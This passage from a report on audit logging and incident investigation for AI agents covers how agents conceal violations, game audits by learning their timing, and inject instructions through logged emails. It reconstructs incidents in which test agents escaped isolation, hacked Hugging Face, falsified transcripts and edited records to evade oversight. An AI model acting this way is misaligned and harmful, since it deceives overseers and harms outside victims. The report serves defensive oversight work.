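If an agent acts only after a record of what it is about to do is safely stored, investigators will have that record even if an intruder destroys the later record of the result. But anyone who can disable the collector that stores these records can then stop the agent. That may be acceptable for payments, but not for a system that answers emergency calls.

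### Evidence beyond the operator's control

An operator with a reason to misreport can bypass every protection its own staff administer. Brian Kuan, whose open-source logging package is the subject of Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026), recommends that an outside witness hold regular checkpoints. Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, but the reasoning holds whoever provides the witness.

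Kuan says that standards such as AIUC-1 now require tamper-evident logging of what AI agents do. A customer should still ask who holds the evidence. A February 2026 concept paper from NIST, the US standards institute, left open how agents should create verifiable records, according to a newsletter from the company TinyFish.

The outside party should not depend on the operator's goodwill. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites a field experiment in Gujarat, India, in which auditors reported less reliably when the firms they audited chose and paid them. A witness that only compares hashes has less room to favour its client than an auditor who inspects a factory, but it can still ignore a late checkpoint to keep the client.

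An independent record may also lack the information needed to show a violation. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a user who tells a shopping agent to search but not to buy. If the agent buys anyway with a valid access token, the retailer sees a normal purchase and completes it. The retailer's log proves the sale, but only the agent's provider holds the instruction not to buy, and the provider may prefer that nobody see it. The retailer can see the violation only if the permission states the limits of the task and reaches the retailer with the order. Fortune also calls for a check before each action and for tamper-evident records.

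### Logged text as untrusted input

Investigators often need to know what an agent read before it acted, and Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording where material inputs came from and when the agent retrieved them. A detailed log therefore contains text written by outsiders, including people who may want to mislead whoever reads it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the email inbox an agent reads is also a source of hostile instructions. A log that copies the emails becomes another source of those instructions.

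The harness should store outside text in its own field and encode it so that no character in it can end the record or start a new one. Otherwise, a carefully written email could produce what looks like a separate entry. Each field should name its source. If an email contains the sentence "the security team has approved this transfer", a reader should see it as a claim by the sender. Only a record from the authorization server should count as an approval.

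Language models that read logs need more protection, because a model may follow an instruction in the text it is supposed to analyse. An ordinary argument can also affect the result. *Who Audits the Auditors?* tested AI auditors on borderline cases and found that an explanation from the system under audit could sway their verdicts. A model that reads logs should have no credentials and no tools for changing anything. A person or a program should check its important conclusions against fields that outsiders cannot write, such as a delivery status from the mail gateway.

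Halo-record avoids much of the problem by storing hashes and redacted summaries of the values passed to tools. But if a planted email caused an agent to leak a file, investigators would have to get the email's full text from another source.

### Flooding

An outsider who can make an agent do a lot of work can flood its log, which can fill buffers and disks and use up reviewers' time. Suppose reviewers can examine 100 alerts a day and normally receive 80, two of them about real incidents. If an outsider triggers another 1,920 false alerts, reviewers who choose at random will examine 5% of the total and have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two real ones.

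More sensitive monitoring would make this worse. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect violations by firms. In the model, a partial investment can create congestion instead of deterrence. When the people reviewing the AI's flags have no spare capacity, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

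The firm could reserve five reviews a day for each of its 20 agents. The other 19 agents each produce about four alerts a day, so a flood of alerts through one agent could not displace theirs. A real incident at the flooded agent could still go unexamined, so the firm should treat the flood itself as an incident and consider pausing that agent. Storage quotas work the same way, provided the collector logs how many records it refused from each source.

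Firms can have AI read the excess, but this is expensive and raises the problem of planted text again. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to the paper, the investigators still had doubts about the AI's findings.

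### When more auditing leads to more concealment

Audits can change how hard violators try to hide what they did. Economists have studied this among people and firms for decades. *Audit Evasion* (2024), for instance, models an organisation that can put effort into making audits less effective. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. In its model, an agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action, and decides how much to conceal the unauthorized one. The provider audits at random and sets the sanctions in the agent's training objective.

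A simple example with invented numbers shows how it works. Complying earns an agent 0 points and violating a rule earns 10, but the agent loses 100 points if an audit finds the violation. An audit finds an open violation 90% of the time. Concealment costs the agent 4 points and reduces that figure to 30%. The expected score for a violation is:

score = gain − cost of concealment − (audit rate × chance that an audit finds the violation × sanction)

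| Audit rate | Score for an open violation | Score for a concealed violation | The agent's best choice | Share of violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | 4.5 | Violate openly | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | Violate and conceal | 3% |
| 25% | −12.5 | −1.5 | Comply | No violations to catch |

Doubling the audit rate from 5% to 10% lowers the share of violations caught, because the agent starts to conceal them. An operator who looked only at the number of detected violations would see it fall by a third and might conclude that the agent had become more obedient. If agents differed in what they gain from a violation, the higher rate could deter some while the rest concealed more.

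To deter this agent, the operator has to make both kinds of violation unprofitable. For the concealed kind, the audit rate must be at least (10 − 4) ÷ (0.3 × 100), or 20%. For the open kind, about 11% is enough. Doubling the sanction halves both figures. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model if three conditions hold:

- Evidence of a violation survives concealment.
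- The agent cannot find out before acting whether an audit will take place.
- The provider can raise the sanction beyond the loss of the reward for the task.

If the agent in the example could erase all the evidence by giving up 4 points, it would always gain a net 6 points from a violation. No audit rate or sanction would change that, because audits would never find anything. The operator would have to make the agent lose more than 10 points by erasing evidence, or reduce the gain from violating, for example by giving credit for stopping when a task has no authorized solution. A record that the agent cannot erase helps by keeping the chance of detection above zero.

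Now suppose the agent can give up 2 points to learn whether an audit is coming. It can then violate the rule openly only when no audit is coming, which earns 10 × (1 − audit rate) − 2 on average. This stays above zero until the audit rate reaches 80%. A larger sanction makes no difference, because the agent never violates the rule when an audit is due. Rare audits with severe sanctions are therefore the most vulnerable to leaks about their timing.

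Similarly, an operator under audit can secretly repeat the random draw until the sample looks harmless. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* calculates that if one draw has a 10% chance of catching a cheat, a sanction of nine times the gain is enough to deter a risk-neutral operator. If the operator can secretly draw five times, it is caught only if all five draws select the bad record. The chance of that is 1 in 100,000, so the sanction would have to be 99,999 times the gain. The auditor therefore has to fix which draw counts before anyone sees the result.

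Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the Hugging Face incident and conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived, but the sanction and the timing of the draw were at fault. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the incident differently, adds that agents have a strong incentive to attack an audit that they find credible and can reach. Both models support placing the audit software, as well as the log, outside the agents' environment.

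The model assumes that agents understand the audit rules and estimate their chances correctly. It also assumes that the sanction affects what the agent does, but Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into the training objective might not change how an agent ranks its options. An agent that uses the provider's computing resources to conceal its actions may also give up nothing of its own, which would make deterrence harder than in the example. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* points out that the result is a theoretical prediction and that the paper does not test the proposed controls in a company's network.

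## Investigating an incident with imperfect records

Investigators of the Hugging Face incident had more records than they could read, and the agents under investigation had falsified some of them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. Agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers published separate reconstructions, and their conclusions differ partly because each group had different records.

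### Early warnings

The agents exchanged messages through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI provided so that they could install software packages. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run in which agents use Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop. |
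| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory. They take it offline and preserve its storage. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt Artifactory. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs, about five and a half hours later. |
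| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

The 27 June alert was timely, and the responders understood much of what was happening. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response were unaware of the message board and its significance in early July. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The June alert came two weeks before the breach and did not stop the agents, so earlier detection would have helped only if someone had also made a different decision.

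OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence that connected the two incidents. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion into its own systems. During its investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These shared identifiers made it easier for both companies to connect the incidents.

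### What the outside researchers received

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information from the report. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data.

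The researchers ended up with two main sources. One was a copy of the part of Artifactory that served as the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries that agents had marked as messages. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After reassembling the files, the researchers counted about 6,000 of them and 63,000 other messages, so the number of entries overstates the amount of communication by a factor of about 17.

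The other source was about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Many of the transcripts were missing small parts. Some ended early, and others had gaps because an agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, had reset to an earlier state and erased the latest activity.

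At least 96 transcripts, more than 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and more careful falsification would be harder to find. The count is a minimum, because their first search for deception missed the falsified entries, and a dedicated search on the third visit still missed at least one known case. Many agents edited other logs they could reach inside their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, because a separate mechanism wrote them.

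The researchers could not read all this material, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers checked excerpts by hand but say that they probably missed other errors.

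### Dating actions after the event

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, for example from a website's response, and estimated the times in between by counting messages.

Suppose an agent sees that it is 14:00 at message 200 and 14:20 at message 300. Linear interpolation puts message 250 at 14:10. But if message 201 started a command that ran for 15 minutes, the agent reached message 250 at about 14:17, so the estimate is about seven minutes early.

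The researchers tested the method by hiding known times and estimating each one from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to occur in clusters, so the tests mostly covered places where estimation is easy.

They then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The researchers had taken ten of their own times from the transcript, and these were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten were estimates, accurate to within a few minutes. This is useful independent evidence, but ten estimates are a small sample. If a quarter of all such estimates were badly wrong, there would still be a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of drawing ten good ones. The sample also left out actions before the first known time or after the last, where the researchers warn that estimates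 may be hours off.

These estimated times are accurate enough to chart activity by the hour, which is how the researchers mostly used them, but not to order two actions a minute apart. One falsified entry appeared to predate the message board, and the researchers suspect its estimated time is wrong. Where one agent answered another, their messages show the order more reliably.

### How the first selection limited the findings

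On their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. This is a sensible way to find out quickly how a break-in happened, but it is poorly suited to establishing how common the behaviour was or how it began.

A search for signs of an attack returns mostly attackers, whether 5% or 95% of the agents took part. It also tends to miss agents that refused to join, stopped before the attack or worked on something that led to it. In this case, the attack grew out of earlier projects to trick the software that scored the tasks, and an agent could have spent days on them without mentioning Hugging Face.

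To measure a suspected gap in the records, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen were about the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers found the author of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search missed, the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

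For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for the message board's address. Some of these were already in the first set. With the larger collection, the researchers reconstructed how the projects developed and discovered the falsified entries. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word in many messages that they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

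The second selection also used a keyword, but this one identified users of the board instead of participants in the attack. The researchers could therefore compare agents that joined the attack with agents that did not. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. The researchers could not have calculated this figure from the first set. The second set could still have missed agents that communicated only by other routes, which the researchers believe carried a small minority of the messages.

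### What a sample can show about missing records

The researchers repeated their test on the larger collection with another 100 random messages, leaving out shared files. For 93 messages, they found the action that had posted the message. For six more, they found the agent, or a script it had written, but not the action itself. They could not trace the last one. (The rows of the report's table add up to 101, so one message may appear twice.)

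To see what such a sample can show, suppose that a share p of all messages comes from agents whose transcripts are missing. A random message is traceable with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n messages in a sample are traceable is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest missing share that is still reasonably compatible with finding no misses is the one that makes this chance 5%:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
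3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an investigator finds no misses in n random trials, the true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This limit is about 3% for 100 trials without a miss and 0.1% for 3,000.

The researchers had one miss, so the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 4.7%. The same method, applied to the seven messages for which they did not find the action, gives about 13%.

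| What is missing | Misses in 100 | Best estimate | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's transcript | 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
| The action that posted the message | 7 | 7% | 13% |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. Both are reasonable best estimates, but the sample alone is barely enough to show that the first figure is at least 95%, and it can show only that the second is at least 87%. The researchers separately estimated that container resets had erased 3–4% of the activity, which fits the second figure. Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate because OpenAI redacted part of the method.

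The limits also depend on each search having given the right answer. OpenAI found six authors where the researchers had found three, so a search can miss authors who are in the collection. An AI agent may also report a match that does not exist, which would make the collection look more complete than it is. Investigators could test for false matches by including some messages whose authors' transcripts they have removed.

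The sample measures the share of messages, not the share of important events. Suppose one agent posted only 20 of the 63,000 messages, but one of them contained a stolen password. A sample of 100 would have about a 3% chance of including any of that agent's messages. To check whether such agents are missing, an investigator should also sample agent names from the board, or trace every message that contains a password.

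The sample also cannot reveal agents that never posted on the board, or messages that someone deleted before OpenAI copied it.

### A copy made after the compromise

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster of machines that ran Artifactory, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. According to OpenAI, agents had also used a forged administrator credential on Artifactory itself on 13 July. Agents may therefore have been able to alter the board for about a week before anyone copied it.

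The researchers found that agents had sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but saw no attempt succeed. They also point out that the agents had little reason to delete anything. They consider tampering unlikely to have materially changed the copy, but cannot rule it out because they had no transcripts from 19 July.

Regular checkpoints from before 13 July, stored where the agents could not reach them, would have let the researchers check the earlier messages. Transcripts are a weaker substitute. If a transcript records an action that posted a message, but the message is missing from the copy, someone may have deleted it.

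The researchers already had some of the data for this check because they had extracted about 110,000 apparently distinct messages from the transcripts for another purpose. This was more than the copy contained. They attribute the difference mainly to duplicates and to messages that agents tried to post but Artifactory rejected, for example because they were too long. Any deleted messages would also add to the difference, so detecting them would require separating the messages Artifactory rejected from those it accepted.

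The storage that OpenAI preserved on 5 July has a similar weakness, because agents had held administrator rights since 26 June. But preserving it prevented later changes, and investigators could compare it with other records from those nine days.

### The victim's reconstruction

Hugging Face started with much less information. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events and an attacker that moved through the company's systems "over a weekend". The company did not know which model had powered the agents and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

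Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. It took these from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with logs from its own platform. Its staff had retrieved only some of the agents' logs from that server while stopping the intrusion.

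The total of 17,613 actions on the company's replay page is an exact count of those Hugging Face recovered, but the agents may have taken more.

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its description of how long the incident lasted. The whole recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for about two and a half. Daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 4,914 of the recovered actions, or 28%, on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered the production systems. An investigator who searched only the logs from the two and a half days would have missed those actions.

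An ordinary search could not read some of the evidence in Hugging Face's logs because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a plain search found only 25% of the exposed passwords and keys that the company identified after decoding the traffic. If the company had replaced only that 25%, the other stolen credentials could have remained usable.

Hugging Face also used AI to read its logs. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

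The two reconstructions differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from the files the agents took that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. The METR and Redwood researchers, who could read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, concluded that most wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. Many agents already believed that their tasks were impossible, so solutions would have been of little use to them. Hugging Face's inference was reasonable, but the transcripts are better evidence of motive.

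Other organisations also held records. The security company HiddenLayer had automatically catalogued two public repositories where the agents stored files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that the company retrieved 510 of the 544 catalogued objects, or 94%. Their upload times span only 8 hours and 36 minutes, or 8%, of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The collection is still valuable because HiddenLayer's platform, which the agents did not control, recorded the upload times.

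### An incident found through network traffic

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a smaller incident a week after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents with access to the open internet had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Between 25 and 28 July, some of them acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

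AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test. Its security team noticed the incident on 28 July because one agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, where the software project was hosted. An ordinary connection to GitHub would not have set off this alarm. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

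Network monitoring does not rely on the agent's transcript, but it can usually detect only that traffic is unusual. AISI's staff had to read records of the agent's activity to find out what it had done. They also needed those records because, after someone challenged the agent, it had edited some of its earlier activity on GitHub to look harmless.

AISI had an advantage over the investigators at OpenAI, because it knew exactly how many runs there were and could review all 122. It found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in ten runs. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine (21%) of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. That percentage is a poor estimate of how often the model behaves this way, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

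The review found no such actions in the other five models' 44 combined runs. Even if the runs were independent and the review missed nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% by the 3/n rule.

### Preserving evidence in the right order

Responders have to stop the harm, but the actions that stop it can destroy evidence. Shutting down a machine erases its memory, and rebuilding a server removes traces of how an intruder got in. When people outside the organisation are at risk, stopping the harm comes first. Otherwise, the following order loses the least evidence:

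1. **Suspend scheduled deletion and note the time.** Retention programs and container resets will otherwise continue to remove records during the investigation.
2. **Cut the network connections but leave the machines running.** The agents can no longer reach anyone outside, and the contents of memory survive.
3. **Copy whatever would disappear soonest.** This includes memory, temporary files, log entries still waiting in a buffer, and the contents of short-lived containers.
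4. **Copy the logs that the agents could alter.** Store the copies where the agents' credentials do not work, hash them, and obtain a timestamp from an outside authority.
5. **Ask other organisations to preserve their records.** Their retention periods may be short, and they may not know that an incident has occurred.
6. **Repair the systems.** Responders can now delete accounts, remove malicious files and rebuild machines.

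Responders should cancel stolen credentials as soon as they find them. They should keep a protected list of the cancelled credentials, because these may also appear in another organisation's logs.

OpenAI's handling of the outside account shows why investigators should copy files before removing them. Its staff preserved the files that agents had stored there, including the Hugging Face credentials, and removed them from public view. If OpenAI had deleted everything immediately, it would have lost the evidence that led it to contact Hugging Face that day.

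Some ways of repairing a system preserve more evidence than others. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A disabled repository can keep its contents, but removing an account may erase its creation date and permissions. Responders should export those details first.

The model is also evidence. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented the outside researchers from testing their explanations by running the model again. A developer could keep the model, its instructions and its settings together and allow supervised tests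 on an isolated machine.

### Reporting gaps and uncertainty

An operator may have to publish its first report before it knows how complete its records are, especially if a legal deadline applies. The report can still be accurate if it states what the investigators searched and what they could not see. In this incident, short summaries could easily overstate what the records support.

| Short summary | What the records support |
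|---|---|
| The agents took 17,613 actions. | Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions. It obtained only some of the agents' logs from the outside server. |
| Agents falsified 7% of the transcripts. | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain some false entries. The search missed at least one other case. |
| Nobody tampered with the message board. | Researchers found only failed attempts up to 13 July. They had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents had administrator rights. |
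| No agent tried to warn a human. | A search by AI found between three and six agents that considered it and none that did it. |

Investigators' failure to find evidence of an event is informative only if their search would probably have detected the event. They can test this by adding known examples to the records and counting how many the search detects. If it detects only half of them, finding no real cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

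The report should also say who selected the records. Wijk and colleagues list the search terms behind each set of transcripts, mark findings they could not repeat on the full collection, and state that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can take that pressure into account.

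Dubach suggests labelling each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. An assessed claim is an interpretation by a named source that states its evidence, such as Hugging Face's view of the agents' motive. The labels are simple enough for a short public notice, though investigators would still have to give numbers and limits separately.

Corrections should carry a date and leave the earlier wording available. Hugging Face first wrote that the agents had accessed test solutions stored in five datasets. On 30 July, it changed this to say that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection to the tests. The older wording remains in a repost by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, and Schneier quoted the newer wording on 3 August. A reader who found only one of these copies would not know that the company had become less certain about what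 the agents took.

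## Legal duties to log, keep, report and delete

Investigators of the Hugging Face incident could use only the records that companies had chosen to keep. The EU's AI Act will make logging compulsory for some AI systems and set a minimum period for keeping the logs. Other rules in Europe and the United States require companies to report serious incidents, sometimes within days. Data protection law can require companies to delete logs, because most logs contain personal data, which companies may not keep for longer than they need.

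### Who must log and who must keep the logs

The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as filtering job applications, scoring credit or triaging emergency calls. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the safety laws in Annex I. *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (Help Net Security, 2026), written by a developer who is building a log-signing tool, says that readers' agents are probably high-risk, but that depends on what each agent is used for. The email agent in Zhao's case would normally fall outside Annex III, but the same software would be covered if a firm used it to filter résumés.

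Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. These definitions are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), reprints the three provisions on logs in a guide for companies.

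| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider, through the system's design | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The provider | It keeps the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer | It keeps the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

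The word "lifetime" applies to the ability to log. A system that runs for ten years must still be able to log in its tenth year, but nobody has to keep the first year's entries until then.

Who must keep the logs depends on who controls them. If a recruitment agency uses a résumé filter that the provider hosts, the provider will usually hold the logs. If the agency runs the filter on its own servers, the duty falls mainly on the agency. If each controls a copy, each has to keep its own. A subcontractor might also hold logs that neither company can retrieve, so the contract should give at least one of the two companies control of those logs.

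Logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, though other EU or national law can change this. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires them to maintain.

Some common retention settings are too short. Six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, so a firm that relied on Microsoft's standard 180-day audit log would fall one to four days short. Claude Code's default of keeping transcripts for 30 days would fall five months short. Providers have to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years under Article 18, so a regulator who investigates in the second year could read what the log was supposed to contain, even though the log itself was gone.

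### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late.

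Many older systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider starts selling a résumé filter in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the logging duties will not apply to that filter, even to copies the provider sells later. But if the provider intended the filter for public authorities, provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An investigator in 2029 could therefore find two similar filters on the market, only one of which has to keep logs.

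The regulation also lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies it supervises to keep any data and documents the Office needs to check compliance. Such an order could stop scheduled deletions, and a company that ignores it risks a fine.

### What Article 12 leaves open

The European Commission's *Article 12* page contains no rule about protecting logs against later changes. A log that someone could have altered unnoticed can still have value as evidence if it can be compared with other records, though the developer writing for Help Net Security argues that it has none. The METR and Redwood researchers learned a great deal from a message board that agents could probably have edited, because they could compare it with the agents' transcripts. But a provider with only one unprotected log will find it hard to convince a regulator that nobody changed it.

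Article 12 requires dates and times only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). These systems must log when each use starts and ends, which database they searched, which input data led to a match and who verified the result. The article sets no limit on clock error, even for these systems. Other systems need times in practice, because nobody could monitor them with an undated log, but the provider can choose how accurate the times are.

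Completeness is also largely up to the provider. The system only has to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of daily operation. Suppose a résumé filter ran on a harness that omitted rejected tool calls, as SWE-agent does. The provider could reasonably argue that a rejected call had no effect, so it was irrelevant. A regulator could just as reasonably reply that an attempt to send an applicant's details to three outside addresses is a clear sign of risk, whether or not it succeeded.

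The article also sets no maximum delay between an event and its log entry, and does not require an alert when logging stops. A provider could meet the article's wording with a system that can log, even if nobody checks the log for gaps.

AESIA's guide goes further, recommending that records be accurate, complete, authentic, available when needed and free of unauthorised changes. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the postponement became law.

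### Two draft standards for logging

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. If the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Two draft standards concern logs. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, contains the technical groundwork, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act.

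Neither logging standard was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its last draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment on 28 May. The catalogue entries for the European versions give publication dates in May and June 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Commission had cited its first harmonised standard under the Act, but that standard covers quality management. A company that follows a logging draft therefore gets no legal presumption yet that it complies with the Act.

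The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, published as CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, recommends ("should") that log entries have timestamps and, where feasible, appear in the order of the events. If a log has timestamps, the draft requires ("shall") that they be accurate enough for the type of event and that the documentation justify their accuracy. A company could therefore defend a five-second timestamp error in a daily summary of a résumé filter, but not in a log meant to show whether an approval came before an email.

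The draft also requires the documentation to specify what happens when logging fails, for instance when the log's memory is full. A provider would have to decide in advance whether its agent stops or continues without a record, but the draft lets the provider choose which. Similarly, the organisation has to identify its own integrity requirements. According to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a later clause requires persistent storage and secure backups for legally required logs, and a governance scheme that determines who can read, write or delete them.

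The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines integrity as "property of accuracy and completeness", which covers more than protection against later changes. A supplier that advertises "integrity" because its log has a hash chain may therefore not meet the draft's definition. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a missing heartbeat could itself be worth logging.

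The draft's rule on retention could matter more. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. If an insulin-dosing system causes damage that doctors typically discover after two years, keeping its logs for only six months would meet the minimum in Article 19 but not the draft's rule. It would arguably also breach Article 19's own requirement that the retention period suit the system's purpose.

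### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Four sets of rules cover much of the reporting by AI developers in Europe and the United States, and they apply to different companies and events. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

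The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets fixed deadlines for these reports for companies that sign it.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines mainly by the amount of computation used in training. It covers a narrower set of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

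| Rules | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock | Can the first report be incomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73, to national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | Yes, with a complete report to follow |
| EU code of practice, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Yes, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
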